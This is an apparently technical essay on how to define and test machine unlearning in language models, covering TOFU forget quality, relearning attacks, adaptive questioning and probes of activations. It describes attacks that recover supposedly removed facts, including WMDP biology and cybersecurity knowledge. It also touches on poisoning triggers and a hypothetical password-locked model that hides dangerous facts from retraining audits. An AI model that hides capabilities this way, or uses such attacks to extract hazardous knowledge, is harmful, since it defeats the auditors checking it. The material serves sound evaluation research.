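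The inequality from Guo and colleagues has no such gap, because the observer receives the whole model. The same ε applies to anything the observer computes from it, whether an answer, a probe's reading or the result of further training. Comparing a few behaviours does not provide this guarantee.

### How forget quality works

The TOFU benchmark compares the behaviour of an unlearned model with that of a never-trained one, using a score called forget quality. Each question about a forgotten author comes with a reworded correct answer and several wrong answers in the same form. For each question, the tester computes:

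Truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the reworded correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for the length of the answers. Suppose a model gives the sentence with "Valparaíso" an adjusted probability of 0.5 and the sentences with other cities an average of 0.05. The truth ratio is 0.1, so the model clearly favours the true answer. A model with no information about Halvorsen would score around 1, or higher if it gives Bergen a higher probability than Valparaíso.

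The tester does this for every forget-set question with both the unlearned model and the never-trained one, which gives two lists of ratios. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the value x at which the share of ratios below x differs most between the two lists. Forget quality is the p-value for this gap, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. A score near 1 means the lists look alike, and a score below 0.05 usually counts as a failure.

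A high score means only that the test found no difference, and a test with few questions can miss a large difference. When the task is to forget two authors, the test has 40 questions, and the two shares can differ by as much as 30 percentage points before the score falls below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, they can differ by a little under 10 points.

The test also compares the ratios without matching them by question. The two lists of ratios could therefore match even if the unlearned model favours the true answer about Halvorsen's birthplace, while the never-trained model happens to favour the true answer about her parents' jobs.

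### High scores and recovered facts

The Microsoft study in which strategic prompts recovered apparently forgotten facts from models shows how much forget quality can miss. Microsoft Research presented the work to general readers in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026), and the figures come from the underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied several unlearning methods to 2, 10 or 20 of them. One method, AltPO, makes the original answer less likely and rewards a plausible alternative.

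They then questioned the models that had unlearned two authors. A second language model asked each of the 40 questions in eight styles and revised its attempts when they failed. A third model, the judge, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attempt.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Success of adaptive questioning, 2 authors |
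|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

The paper reports the 87.5% for the "unprotected base model", presumably the TOFU-trained model before unlearning. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO have nearly perfect forget quality, yet questioning them succeeded almost as often as questioning a model that had not undergone unlearning.

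Forget quality detects some failures. Two other methods, which changed only the prompt, scored 0.006 or less with 20 authors. But small differences between scores mean little. With 40 questions, a score of 0.919 corresponds to a largest gap of five questions and 0.765 to a largest gap of six, so NPO and RMU differ by one question in the two-author column.

Some of the recovered facts are very hard to explain as guesses. The AltPO model generated the claim that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a sentence about how another author's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology. Other recoveries are much weaker evidence, including the paper's main example, the SimNPO model's answer that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which his surname practically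 gives away.

The judge made mistakes too. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one error, the judge gave 0.739, well above the threshold, to a SimNPO model's reply that listed Al-Kuwaiti's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. Gupta and colleagues report no success rate for a never-trained model under the same questioning, so it isn't clear how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% success rate comes from lucky guesses and scoring errors.

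Plain questions in other languages revealed far less. The researchers translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) overlapped substantially with the correct answer. The scoring for this test counted matching words, so it may have missed correct answers in another script. Still, the contrast suggests that adaptive questioning mattered more than a simple change of wording.

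The study is evidence against forget quality as a measurement, but not against the definition. A never-trained model could not have learned about the Prix Goncourt. If questioning gets an unlearned model to mention the prize, an observer can tell the two models apart, and the definition correctly counts the unlearning as a failure. Forget quality missed the difference because it used one statistic on a fixed set of questions. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) makes the same criticism of TOFU, WMDP and two other benchmarks, none of which tests a model against someone who adapts to its answers.

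Naderloui and colleagues test indistinguishability more directly by running the guessing game as an experiment. In one version, an observer sees a model's output on a particular training example and has to say whether the model unlearned that example or was retrained without it. In another, the observer has to say whether an example was unlearned or was never in the training data. Most of the methods they tested did not come close to matching retraining, and some individual examples fared badly in ways that the average scores did not show.

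For one method based on gradient ascent, the observer identified up to 54% of unlearned seven-word sequences while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Under a guarantee with δ = 0, the rate of correct identifications can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, so a ratio of 54 would rule out any ε below about 4.

### Who gets to call it unlearning

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the name "machine unlearning" for this definition and would call the other goals suppression, editing, refusal or alignment. Their main argument concerns derived capabilities, which are abilities that a model gained from the forget set but that extend beyond the examples in it.

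One proposed test for a model trained on copied mathematical reasoning is to give it new problems of a different kind after unlearning. A high score can be a sign that unlearning failed, unlike in the usual tests of whether an unlearned model still works. The score should fall to the level of a model never trained on the copied reasoning, and no further. If that model would have been just as good at mathematics, the unlearned model may keep its ability.

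Data poisoning is a clearer case. An attacker plants training examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. After unlearning, whether the trigger still works matters much more than whether the model can repeat the planted examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour. Nobody wants to keep this behaviour, so a developer can't excuse the failure as necessary to protect something useful.

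Yoon, Jun and No (2026) answer several objections, including that retraining a large model is too expensive to serve as a standard. They reply that a goal can be hard to reach and still correctly describe what someone claims to have done. When retraining isn't feasible, they accept a stated substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved just before the forget set entered training. The saved copy is a poor substitute if the forget set came early, because it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, the slides for their conference presentation, they also concede that nobody can check indistinguishability directly. Proving that retraining took place is a separate problem.

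A second objection is that removing a dangerous ability or a person's name is also a kind of forgetting, and often requires no access to the training data. Yoon and colleagues agree that such work is valuable, but argue that its success depends on what someone decides the model should no longer say, whereas a forget set and a retrained model fix the target independently of anyone's preferences. A related objection is that not answering is good enough. They reply that it sometimes is, but that a model can decline every question about the forget set and still keep an ability it gained from that data.

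Others would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise, provided that each term has its own standard of evidence, so little disagreement about the word remains.

Some later papers use TOFU without its never-trained model and count low overlap with the correct answers as success. A model that refuses to answer then gets the best possible score, even though a never-trained model would get some answers partly right.

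### When the retain set gives the answer away

Yoon and colleagues also consider the objection that a retrained model may be the wrong target, since it can still state a fact that is in the retain set. They accept this consequence and hold that a properly unlearned model should be able to state the fact too.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, reject indistinguishability from a model never trained on the data as the standard for unlearning. They built three image datasets and one question-and-answer dataset in which each item had several near-copies, then removed an item but kept its near-copies. Most unlearning methods left traces of the removed item. They could also retrain the image models from scratch, and traces remained even then. They conclude that retraining can fall short of unlearning because the near-copies carry the same influence as the item.

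Retraining without an item always meets the definition from Ginart and colleagues, because that definition uses retraining as the standard. Yoon and colleagues take an item's influence to be the difference it made to the model given everything else in the training data, while Xu and colleagues also count what the item shares with its near-copies. The experiments by Xu and colleagues are best read as showing how much a model can keep and still meet the retraining definition.

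After unlearning, a model may also be able to infer the target fact from related facts it retains. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested unlearning on facts from large encyclopaedic datasets. They found that models could often infer facts that seemed to have been erased, and that even related facts that a model held with low confidence could seriously undermine unlearning.

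Suppose the retain set contained an interview in which Halvorsen recalls that her family never left Valparaíso until she was six. A model never trained on her profile could still infer her birthplace from the interview, so exact unlearning of the profile would not remove that ability. This would satisfy Halvorsen if she only wanted the developer to stop using her profile, but the same result would not satisfy Dorian, who wants the accusation of fraud gone wherever it came from. The developer could add every document that supports the inference to the forget set, but would have to find them all, and the model would lose whatever else it learned from them.

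### Guessing instead of declining

Asked about Halvorsen's birthplace, a never-trained model wrongly answers "Bergen", while the refusing model gives no answer. Most users would prefer the refusal to a confident mistake, but under this definition the mistake is the correct behaviour. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can increase the number of made-up answers, and that this may be unwelcome when the data was removed to protect someone. They reply that unlearning concerns the data's influence on the model, not the accuracy of its answers.

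That reply is consistent, though it won't comfort someone about whom the model now invents things. The definition does have the advantage of hiding the removal request. If a model declines questions about Halvorsen but answers them about every other novelist, users can infer that somebody asked for her removal, which they couldn't do if it guessed about her as it does about any unknown writer.

Whether an unlearned model should guess or decline also depends on how the developer trains its models. If they are trained to answer "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar names, the never-trained model will give that answer about Halvorsen, and the unlearned model should too. One of the unlearned models in the Microsoft study replied that its training data held no details about Al-Kuwaiti. That was false, but a never-trained model might have given the same reply correctly.

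### The order of earlier training

Developers usually train a language model in stages, for instance on general text, then instruction following, then mathematics and safety. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) shows that the order of these stages affects the results of later unlearning.

One proof concerns a linear model with more weights than it needs. Two copies train on datasets A and B in opposite orders, so they end up with slightly different weights. Both then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set. Each step amplifies the part of the difference that the forget set acts on. If that part grows by 5% per step, it is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The predictions of the two copies move apart exponentially, so eventually at least one of them is far from any given target.

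To see whether this happens in language models, the researchers trained five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages. The stages covered instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three always kept the same order. The researchers then made every model unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

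Wherever the refusal stage was placed in training, removing it leaves the same three stages in the same order. All four versions of a model therefore share the same never-trained target, and the same unlearning procedure should bring them all close to it. Instead, the versions diverged within a few steps. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the stages.

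Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals had come last, with the smallest drop in their log probability in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when they had come first and only 2.9 when they had come last.

The training order also affected whether unlearning one wording carried over to another. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a model two phrasings of the same unsafe answer and then made it unlearn one of them. The other phrasing also became unlikely under two of the six training orders, but not under the other four.

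Yu and colleagues did not train a model without the data for comparison. They argue that this was unnecessary because models that diverge from one another can't all match a single target. Retraining also gives varying results, so a small divergence would be weak evidence, but a difference of 20 points on a mathematics test is unlikely to be due to chance.

They describe the result as an impossibility triangle, in which no unlearning method can match retraining, work without knowing the order of earlier training, and use only the forget set, all at once. The result doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, such as gradient difference and RMU, or certified methods like that of Guo and colleagues. It therefore limits a family of methods but doesn't invalidate the definition, since each model still has a well-defined target, a version never trained on the forget set. However, if a company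 releases a model's weights without its training history, an outsider who doesn't know the order of the stages can't train that version for comparison, even with all the data and enough computing power.

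## No information about the answer left in the weights

A developer who wants to remove a dangerous fact from a model may care whether anyone could still get it from the weights, but not whether the result matches a model retrained from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal for this case in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their definition concerns one question and its answer, so it doesn't refer to a model never trained on the fact.

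### If the answer had been different

Under Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning has removed the information about an answer if a different true answer would not have led to predictably different final weights. The comparison assumes that the training data would have contained the other answer and that the developer would have trained the model and unlearned the answer in the same way. The weights could still differ by chance. In Deeb and Roger's example, the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right year is 1948, but if 1949 would have led to the same range of unlearned weights, nobody can work out the year from them.

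As a formula, the requirement is:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after the unlearning procedure U. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an observer knows only that Halvorsen comes from one of four equally likely cities. The observer's uncertainty is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the city. If the weights reveal the city, they carry 2 bits of information about it. If they narrow it down to two equally likely cities, they carry 1 bit, and if they leave all four equally likely, they carry none.

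In principle, a developer could check this by training four models on versions of Halvorsen's profile that each give a different birthplace (Valparaíso, Lima, Oslo or Bergen), and then unlearning the profile from each model. The procedure passes if an observer with full access to the weights can only guess which model came from which profile. The refusing model would fail because its weights still depend on the city it learned, even though its replies don't.

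Leaving no information about the answer in the weights is, like exact unlearning, a property of a procedure. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) acknowledge in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* that information is usually defined for random quantities, whereas a developer has one fixed set of weights. Mutual information therefore makes sense here only if we consider the other answers the model might have learned.

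### Facts that nobody could guess

Some answers can be partly inferred from general knowledge. Rough knowledge of what the World Health Organization is would be enough to rule out that it is a million years old, even if no training document gave its founding date. Deeb and Roger therefore limit their definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess, such as whether it was founded in 1948 or 1949.

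Unlearning can remove all information about Halvorsen's birthplace without damaging other knowledge only if her birthplace is unrelated to her surname. Otherwise, a model that recognises Norwegian names has some information about her birthplace, and unlearning would have to damage its knowledge of names to remove that information completely.

The restriction makes the definition hard to apply to abilities. Deeb and Roger accept that their method doesn't cover the ability to write code, for example, because coding is hard to split into independent facts. Roger is more hopeful in a post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, where he argues that skills also depend on knowledge a model could lose, such as Python's syntax.

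### What indistinguishability implies

Exact unlearning meets this definition whenever the retain set is silent on the fact. Suppose Halvorsen's birthplace appears only in her profile and nothing else in the training data hints at it. Exact unlearning requires that, for every possible set of weights w and every possible city y:

P(unlearning gives w, if the city is y) = P(retraining gives w, if the city is y)

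Retraining leaves out the profile, so the city does not affect the distribution of the retrained weights. The unlearned weights have that same distribution, so they contain no information about the city.

The same reasoning limits the information when the match is only approximate. Let Q(w) be the probability that retraining gives the weights w. Under (ε, 0)-indistinguishability, the probability that unlearning gives w is at most e^ε times Q(w), whatever the city. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two is therefore never more than ε, and neither is its average. Mutual information is the average of a similar logarithm, with Q replaced by the overall distribution of unlearned weights across all the cities. That distribution gives the lowest average of any that doesn't depend on the city, so:

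I(U(θ); Y) ≤ ε nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. With ε at 0.1, the weights carry at most 0.14 of the 2 bits in the answer to a four-way question. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, prove a tighter limit of about ε²/2 nats for small ε, or about 0.007 bits here. With ε at 5, the simple limit of ε nats is 7.2 bits, which guarantees nothing because the answer contains only 2. The limit also requires δ to be zero. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that even a tiny δ rules out any useful general limit for a whole dataset.

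Weights can carry no information about an answer and still be easy to tell apart from those of a model retrained without the data. If a developer sets every weight to zero, the weights contain no information about Halvorsen, but the model no longer works. Golatkar and colleagues note that replacing the weights with a constant trivially satisfies their condition for forgetting, so they also require the model to stay accurate on the retained data.

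A working model can also meet one definition and fail the other. Suppose a model outputs a statement that somebody had Halvorsen's profile deleted, but its weights would be the same whichever city the profile had named. The weights then contain no information about the birthplace, but anyone who reads the output can tell that the profile was once in the training data. That would satisfy a developer worried about misuse, but perhaps not someone who wanted the removal itself to stay private.

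### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

No developer will train a large language model several times with different answers, so Deeb and Roger estimate the remaining information with an attack. They start with facts that the model recalls correctly and that give no information about one another, and split them at random into a large set T and a small set V. The developer makes the model unlearn both sets. An attacker then trains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V.

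If the model has only learned to hold back facts of this kind, practice at answering questions about T should undo the habit, and the facts in V should return as well. If unlearning really removed them, the model should do no better than chance on V, because nothing in T can teach it the answers. Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining on T / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

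A recovery rate of 100% means that unlearning made no lasting difference. Even after complete removal, the rate should be well above zero, because a model without the facts still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 80%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 25/80, or about 31%.

Later papers sometimes use similar words for a different measure. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts the accuracy before retraining from the accuracy after it. A method that barely unlearned anything can score well on this measure, because its accuracy barely fell and so has little room to rise during retraining.

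### From accuracy to bits

Deeb and Roger link their test to the definition informally. High accuracy on V means that the weights must hold a lot of information, while accuracy near chance means that they probably hold little. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes the first half of this precise. For four equally likely answers and an error rate e, it gives:

Information per question ≥ 2 − h(e) − e × log₂ 3

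The 2 is the number of bits needed to identify one of four answers. The term h(e) equals −e × log₂ e − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e) and measures the uncertainty about whether the model's guess is right. The last term measures the uncertainty about which of the other three answers is right when the guess is wrong.

If an unlearned model gets 85% of the questions in V right after retraining, the error rate is 0.15. Then h(e) is 0.61 and the last term is 0.24, which leaves at least 1.15 bits per question. The same calculation for other scores gives:

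| Accuracy on V after retraining | Least information per question |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 bits |
| 85% | 1.15 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 0.42 bits |

A model that gets every multiple-choice question wrong still reveals information about the correct answers. On a question with four options, anyone who notices the pattern can rule out the model's choice, which leaves three options and provides 0.42 bits of information. With only two options, ruling out the model's choice gives the correct answer. A training method that pushes the correct answer below all the others therefore leaves information behind, even though the score looks perfect. The discussion under Roger's post raises the same problem with replacing every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, because an attacker who noticed this could reverse the answers.

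The inequality can show that information is present but not that it is absent. If the score is 25%, the model may lack the facts, or it may hold them in a form that this attack didn't bring out.

The step from the model's guesses to its weights relies on the data processing inequality, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) uses in the same way. Computing something from existing data cannot add information about an answer. The attacker has the weights and T, and T contains no information about V, so any information in the guesses came from the weights.

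The figures are based on measured accuracy, and a score of 85% on 157 questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Even if the true accuracy were 79%, the lower end of that range, the weights would hold more than 0.9 bits per question.

### The 2024 experiment

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts:

- **Years** covers major events of the 20th century, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. The wrong options are nearby years.
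- **MMLU** is a widely used collection of exam questions. They grouped its subjects into ten categories with little in common, and used four for T, one for V and five as the retain set.
- **WMDP-Deduped** is a version of WMDP without questions that share information.
- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model could know these, so they first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

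In each case, T had 628 facts and V had 157. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, then multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so that unlearning had to remove the facts and not just the model's ability to recall them in one format. They repeated this with a second choice of V and averaged the results.

The three main unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on sentences that stated the wrong options as facts. Almost any method can remove knowledge if it is allowed to wreck the model, so the comparison covered only versions in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

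For the three sets of facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Training on wrong answers had lowered accuracy less than the other methods, so its high recovery rate is less surprising. Gradient difference and RMU had lowered accuracy, but retraining brought it back almost to its original level. Since T contained none of the answers in V, most of the information must still have been in the weights.

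On Years, Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years, so the 5% limit doesn't explain the result.

They also tested whether the attack can recover knowledge that is certainly still in the weights. They trained a model on the random birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied gradient difference only to the second half. The first half stayed the same, so the weights must still have contained the birthdays. To make the test harder, they used other people's birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to stop giving some birthdays while still answering questions about others. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%.

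### Facts from fine-tuning

The random birthdays gave a very different result when the researchers used ordinary unlearning on the whole model. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. For these two methods, accuracy on V must therefore also have been below 35%, close to chance, so they may really have removed most of the birthdays.

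The first version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining recovered the information. Some names in the dataset had mistakenly been included more than once with different years of birth. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the data, and the recovery largely disappeared. The results for the other three datasets did not change.

Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that handle images as well as text. Many unlearning methods amount to running fine-tuning in reverse. Facts added by fine-tuning are relatively isolated, whereas facts from the original training may be entangled with other useful knowledge.

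A reader of Roger's post suggests another explanation, that random birthdays may be easier to erase because they are unconnected and the model has to memorise each one separately. A reply points out that the exact years of historical events are also largely unrelated. If this were why birthdays were easier to erase, Years should have been easier to unlearn than WMDP and MMLU, but it wasn't.

One dataset can't settle this, and the result for RMU shows that facts learned in fine-tuning are not always easy to remove. But the dataset is a good reason for caution about TOFU, where models also learn the facts by fine-tuning. A method that removes facts about TOFU's invented authors may only hide what a model learned from billions of web pages.

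### Why T must teach nothing about V

If the facts in T contain clues to those in V, the attack may teach the model the answers it was meant to uncover, so a high score would not show that any knowledge survived. To rule this out for the random birthdays, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on V was 31.2%, slightly above chance. Choosing the best of several runs inflates the score, so this result gives little reason to think that some birthdays reveal others.

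For the same reason, they cut WMDP from 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. Many questions tested the same fact in different words, or used the same template to test a skill. The filter was deliberately strict and also removed many questions that were probably fine.

TOFU doesn't meet this condition. Feng, Xu and colleagues (*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, 2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model older than the benchmark, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the authors' profiles. The profiles evidently follow patterns that let a model guess some answers from others. A similar rise in an unlearned model would therefore be weak evidence that it had kept any of the unlearned information.

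Feng and colleagues extend the criticism to attacks that change only the prompt. Łucki and colleagues had optimised a 100-token prefix that raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that a prefix of that length can hold about 1,500 bits and that encoding enough correct answers to reach that accuracy takes only about 1,430, so the prefix itself could have supplied the answers.

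The prefix had room for the answers but may not have contained them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so any answers it contained to the other questions would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the original model, which the procedure also used. Feng and colleagues show that such a transfer is possible. They trained a model on all the answers and used it to optimise a prefix, which raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

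When facts can't be fully independent, a tester can give the same retraining to a model never trained on them and count only the difference between the two models. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge-graph embeddings, models that represent things and the relations between them as lists of numbers. The model never trained on the missing facts also picked up some of them, so without the comparison, the test would have overstated how much the unlearned model retained. But for facts from a language model's original training, there is usually no such model to compare with, so the facts have to be independent.

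Measured recovery also depends on the question format. Feng and colleagues found that retrained models regained their original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when they picked a letter, but some of them, especially those unlearned with NPO, did not when scored on the full text of the answers. Under the information definition, the higher score is evidence that information about the answers remained in the weights, as long as the retraining taught no answers. A lower score in another format doesn't cancel that evidence.

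### Results since 2024

The 88% recovery rate applies to methods from 2024, and some newer ones do much better on the same kind of test. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, trace the earlier failures to the 5% loss of general accuracy that Deeb and Roger allowed. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded when the loss on the retain set first rose by more than 0.1%. Retraining usually reversed the unlearning done after this point, but the earlier unlearning lasted.

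Their explanation is that careless unlearning damages general knowledge that many facts depend on. A model can become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France because it has lost that fact, or because it no longer handles the word "capital" properly. In their measurements, unlearning France's capital weakened the model's knowledge of Spain's capital 84% as much. Retraining on other facts repairs the shared knowledge, and the model can then recall the supposedly forgotten fact. This would also explain why stronger RMU didn't help Deeb and Roger, since it mostly did more of the same damage.

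*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes a different explanation, in which unlearning adds a single mechanism that blocks all the forgotten facts, so retraining on a few of them removes the block for the rest. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that restoring a few dozen neurons can bring back suppressed answers. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that information survives in the weights when retraining on T works.

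Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The table compares RMU with the strongest method they report for the two WMDP sets, which combines several recent techniques. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on the forgotten facts before and after retraining on T.

| Facts | Original model | RMU | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
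| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

RMU and the combined method look similar before retraining. After retraining, the RMU model scores 64.3% on Years, which gives a lower bound of 0.49 bits of information per question, not far below the original model's bound of 0.60 bits. The combined method's model scores 26.4% on biology, which gives a bound close to zero. The combined method also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, by only about one point from the original's 65.1%, whereas RMU lowered them by between 8 and 20 points. The WMDP sets are small after filtering, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the methods is much larger.

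### When retraining finds nothing

A score near chance is better evidence of removal after retraining than before it, but it still doesn't establish that the mutual information is zero. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case retraining on the facts in T wouldn't recover those in V. Xiao and colleagues mainly tested their method against retraining, so other attacks might recover more.

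The discussion under Roger's post describes a more worrying case, a model that recalls dangerous facts only when the prompt contains a password and that also resists further training. Retraining on T would not reveal these facts, although they would still be in the weights.

The definition detects this if it is applied to many facts together. Suppose a password of 20 random characters, worth about 130 bits, hides the answers to all 785 questions in WMDP-Deduped. At 2 bits each, the answers amount to 1,570 bits, so the weights must still carry at least 1,440 bits about them. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every password and see which one gave sensible answers. But a random password at least as long as a single answer can hide that answer completely. The weights would then carry no information about it for anyone without the password, so the fact would count as removed under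 the definition. A developer who had kept the password could still bring it back.

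## Absence from internal representations

A fact stored in the weights affects an answer only if the model computes something with it, and anyone who has the model can record that computation. A third definition of removal therefore concerns activations instead of weights. Under this definition, a fact is removed if no permitted reader can extract it from the activations. A reader is any program that takes activations as input and guesses the answer.

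Whether a model passes this test depends on which methods the tester allows for reading its activations. If the only method allowed is the model's own last step, which turns the final activations into word probabilities, the test amounts to asking the model a question, and the refusing model in the Halvorsen example passes. If the tester allows every possible program and any number of prompts, the test is almost the same as checking whether the weights contain the information, because someone who records enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can in principle work out its weights. In practice, researchers allow something in between, usually a small classifier and a fixed set of questions.

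### Linear probes

The most common reader is a linear probe. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's activations reveal where a novelist was born. In Llama 3.1 8B, each word has 4,096 activations at the end of a layer. Call this list h. For each candidate city, the probe has its own list of 4,096 numbers, w, and a constant, b:

Score for a city = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The tester trains w and b on novelists whose birthplaces are known, without changing the language model, and then runs the model on a question about Halvorsen. If the probe picks Valparaíso while the model answers Oslo, the right answer may have been available inside the model all along.

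Testers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's representations. But even a linear probe can memorise its training labels: with 4,096 parameters per city and only a few hundred training examples, it can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. A probe's score is therefore informative only on examples outside its training set.

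### Usable information

Usable information is the amount of information that a limited reader can extract. For a set of permitted readers V and an answer Y, it is:

Usable information = H(Y) − lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | h) for any reader f in V

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the activations, and f(Y | h) is the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer. With four equally likely cities, H(Y) is 2 bits. If the best permitted reader always gives the right city a probability of 50%, the average of −log₂ f(Y | h) is 1 bit, which leaves 1 bit of usable information. If no permitted reader does better than 25%, there is no usable information.

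Shannon information, which the formulas for information in the weights use, is the special case of usable information in which V contains every possible reader. With a more limited V, usable information can be much smaller. Suppose a model represents whether a novelist was born by the sea with two activations, each either +1 or −1. Matching signs mean yes, opposite signs mean no, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 50%, so it extracts 0 bits, while a reader that multiplies the two activations extracts the full 1 bit.

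A model's processing can increase the usable information about an answer, but not the Shannon information. If a later layer multiplies the two activations, a linear probe can read the answer there, even though one on the earlier layer found nothing. Testing a single layer is therefore not enough to show that a fact is absent.

### What two models have in common

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use limited readers to compare a model before and after unlearning. B stands for the original model's activations on a text, and U for the unlearned model's activations on the same text. Y is a yes-or-no label that indicates whether the text belongs to the forget set. A technique called partial information decomposition divides what B and U reveal about Y into four parts: what only B reveals, what only U reveals, what each reveals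 separately (the shared part), and what appears only when someone combines them. The first three parts satisfy:

I(Y; B) = only in B + shared

I(Y; U) = only in U + shared

Goel and colleagues call the part found only in B "unlearned knowledge" and the shared part "residual knowledge". To estimate the shared part, they train two linear probes to predict the label, one on the final hidden layer of each model. The probes train together on a joint loss:

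Loss = ½ × (error on B + error on U) + β × disagreement

The error is the average negative log probability of the correct label, and disagreement is the average difference between the two probes' predictions. A large β forces the probes to make nearly the same prediction for each text, so they can use only information present in both models' activations. Residual knowledge is H(Y) minus the average error of the two probes. Goel and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound because a better pair of probes might extract more.

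They tested the measure on TOFU with models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The results for the Llama model, with 8 billion weights, were:

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 bits | 0.32 bits |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 bits | 0.26 bits |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 bits | 0.14 bits |
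| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 bits |

A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit, so 0.41 bits is a lot for a method whose forget quality is well above the usual failure threshold. Residual knowledge also helped predict which models were easy to attack. Across the three families, it correlated with the success of a fine-tuning attack at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

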